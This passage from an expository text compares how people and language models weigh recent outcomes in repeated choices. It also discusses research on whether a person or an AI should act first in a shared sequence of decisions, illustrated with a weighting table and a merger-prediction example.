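The order of choices differed greatly between people and the models. Horowitz and Plonsky calculated how often choices matched the simple rule of picking whatever paid more in the last round. Across four tasks, people's choices matched the rule 67% of the time, and the models' choices 78% to 91%. Right after a rare loss, the models mostly avoided the gamble, but one round later they chose it almost as often as if the loss had not happened.

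People showed the wavy recency effect described earlier, but the models didn't. People who had passed up the gamble were also more likely to take it next time after seeing it lose 10 than after seeing it win 1 (58% compared with 48%). Horowitz and Plonsky interpret this as a general tendency to switch after a surprise.

The models matched the last-round rule more than 80% of the time even in a version where every prompt included a complete list of past choices and payoffs. A designer who used these models to test a partner model with k = 1 would find strong support for it, but that support would reflect the models' behavior rather than people's. Newer models may behave differently, so a designer would have to repeat the comparison for each one. Comparing average choice rates is not enough, because the 2024 models would have passed that test.

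### Who should go first?

Differences in memory could also affect how people and AI systems divide a job. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulated a person and an AI agent who each make a series of decisions that turn out well or badly. The simulated person gives more weight to recent results, while the AI weights all results in its window equally. If either one's weighted average of past results is above a threshold, its next decision tends to be good, so both success and failure tend to repeat. Whoever goes second starts with some of the first one's results.

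Suppose the threshold is one half and the second agent inherits five results. The table compares equal weighting, a discount of 0.5 per decision, and an agent that ignores the past and chooses at random.

| Results taken over, oldest first | Even weighting | Discount of 0.5 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good, good, good, bad | 80% good, so it continues well | 48% good, so it goes wrong | Good half the time |
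| Bad, bad, bad, bad, good | 20% good, so it continues badly | 52% good, so it recovers | Good half the time |

An AI that weights the past evenly preserves the start it inherits, whether good or bad. Sen and Jakkaraju found the best results when such an AI took over from a person who had done well. When the person had done badly, an AI that searched at random did better because it could escape the bad start.

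Many organizations do the reverse and let AI produce options for people to refine. In the simulation, the benefit of this order shrank as the person had to build on more of the AI's decisions, because the person relied too heavily on the latest ones.

This advice assumes that people favor recent results more than the AI does. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that some of their findings follow closely from the rules they gave the agents, and that a skeptical reader could see the model as comparing any two agents that differ in recency bias. In Horowitz and Plonsky's study, language models favored the last outcome more than people did. With an AI like that, the roles in the simulation would be reversed, and the person would be the better one to go second after a good start. A manager would have to find out how the person and the AI each use past results before choosing the order, and also whether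 the first one's work was good.

Sen and Jakkaraju also compared the two orders in a real task, predicting how share prices respond to merger announcements. An expert who chose the variables first and then let the machine refine the formula did better than a machine that began with a broad search. The machine-first formula fitted past deals too closely and worked less well on later ones. The expert's knowledge of mergers could explain this result, regardless of how much weight the expert or the machine gives to past information.
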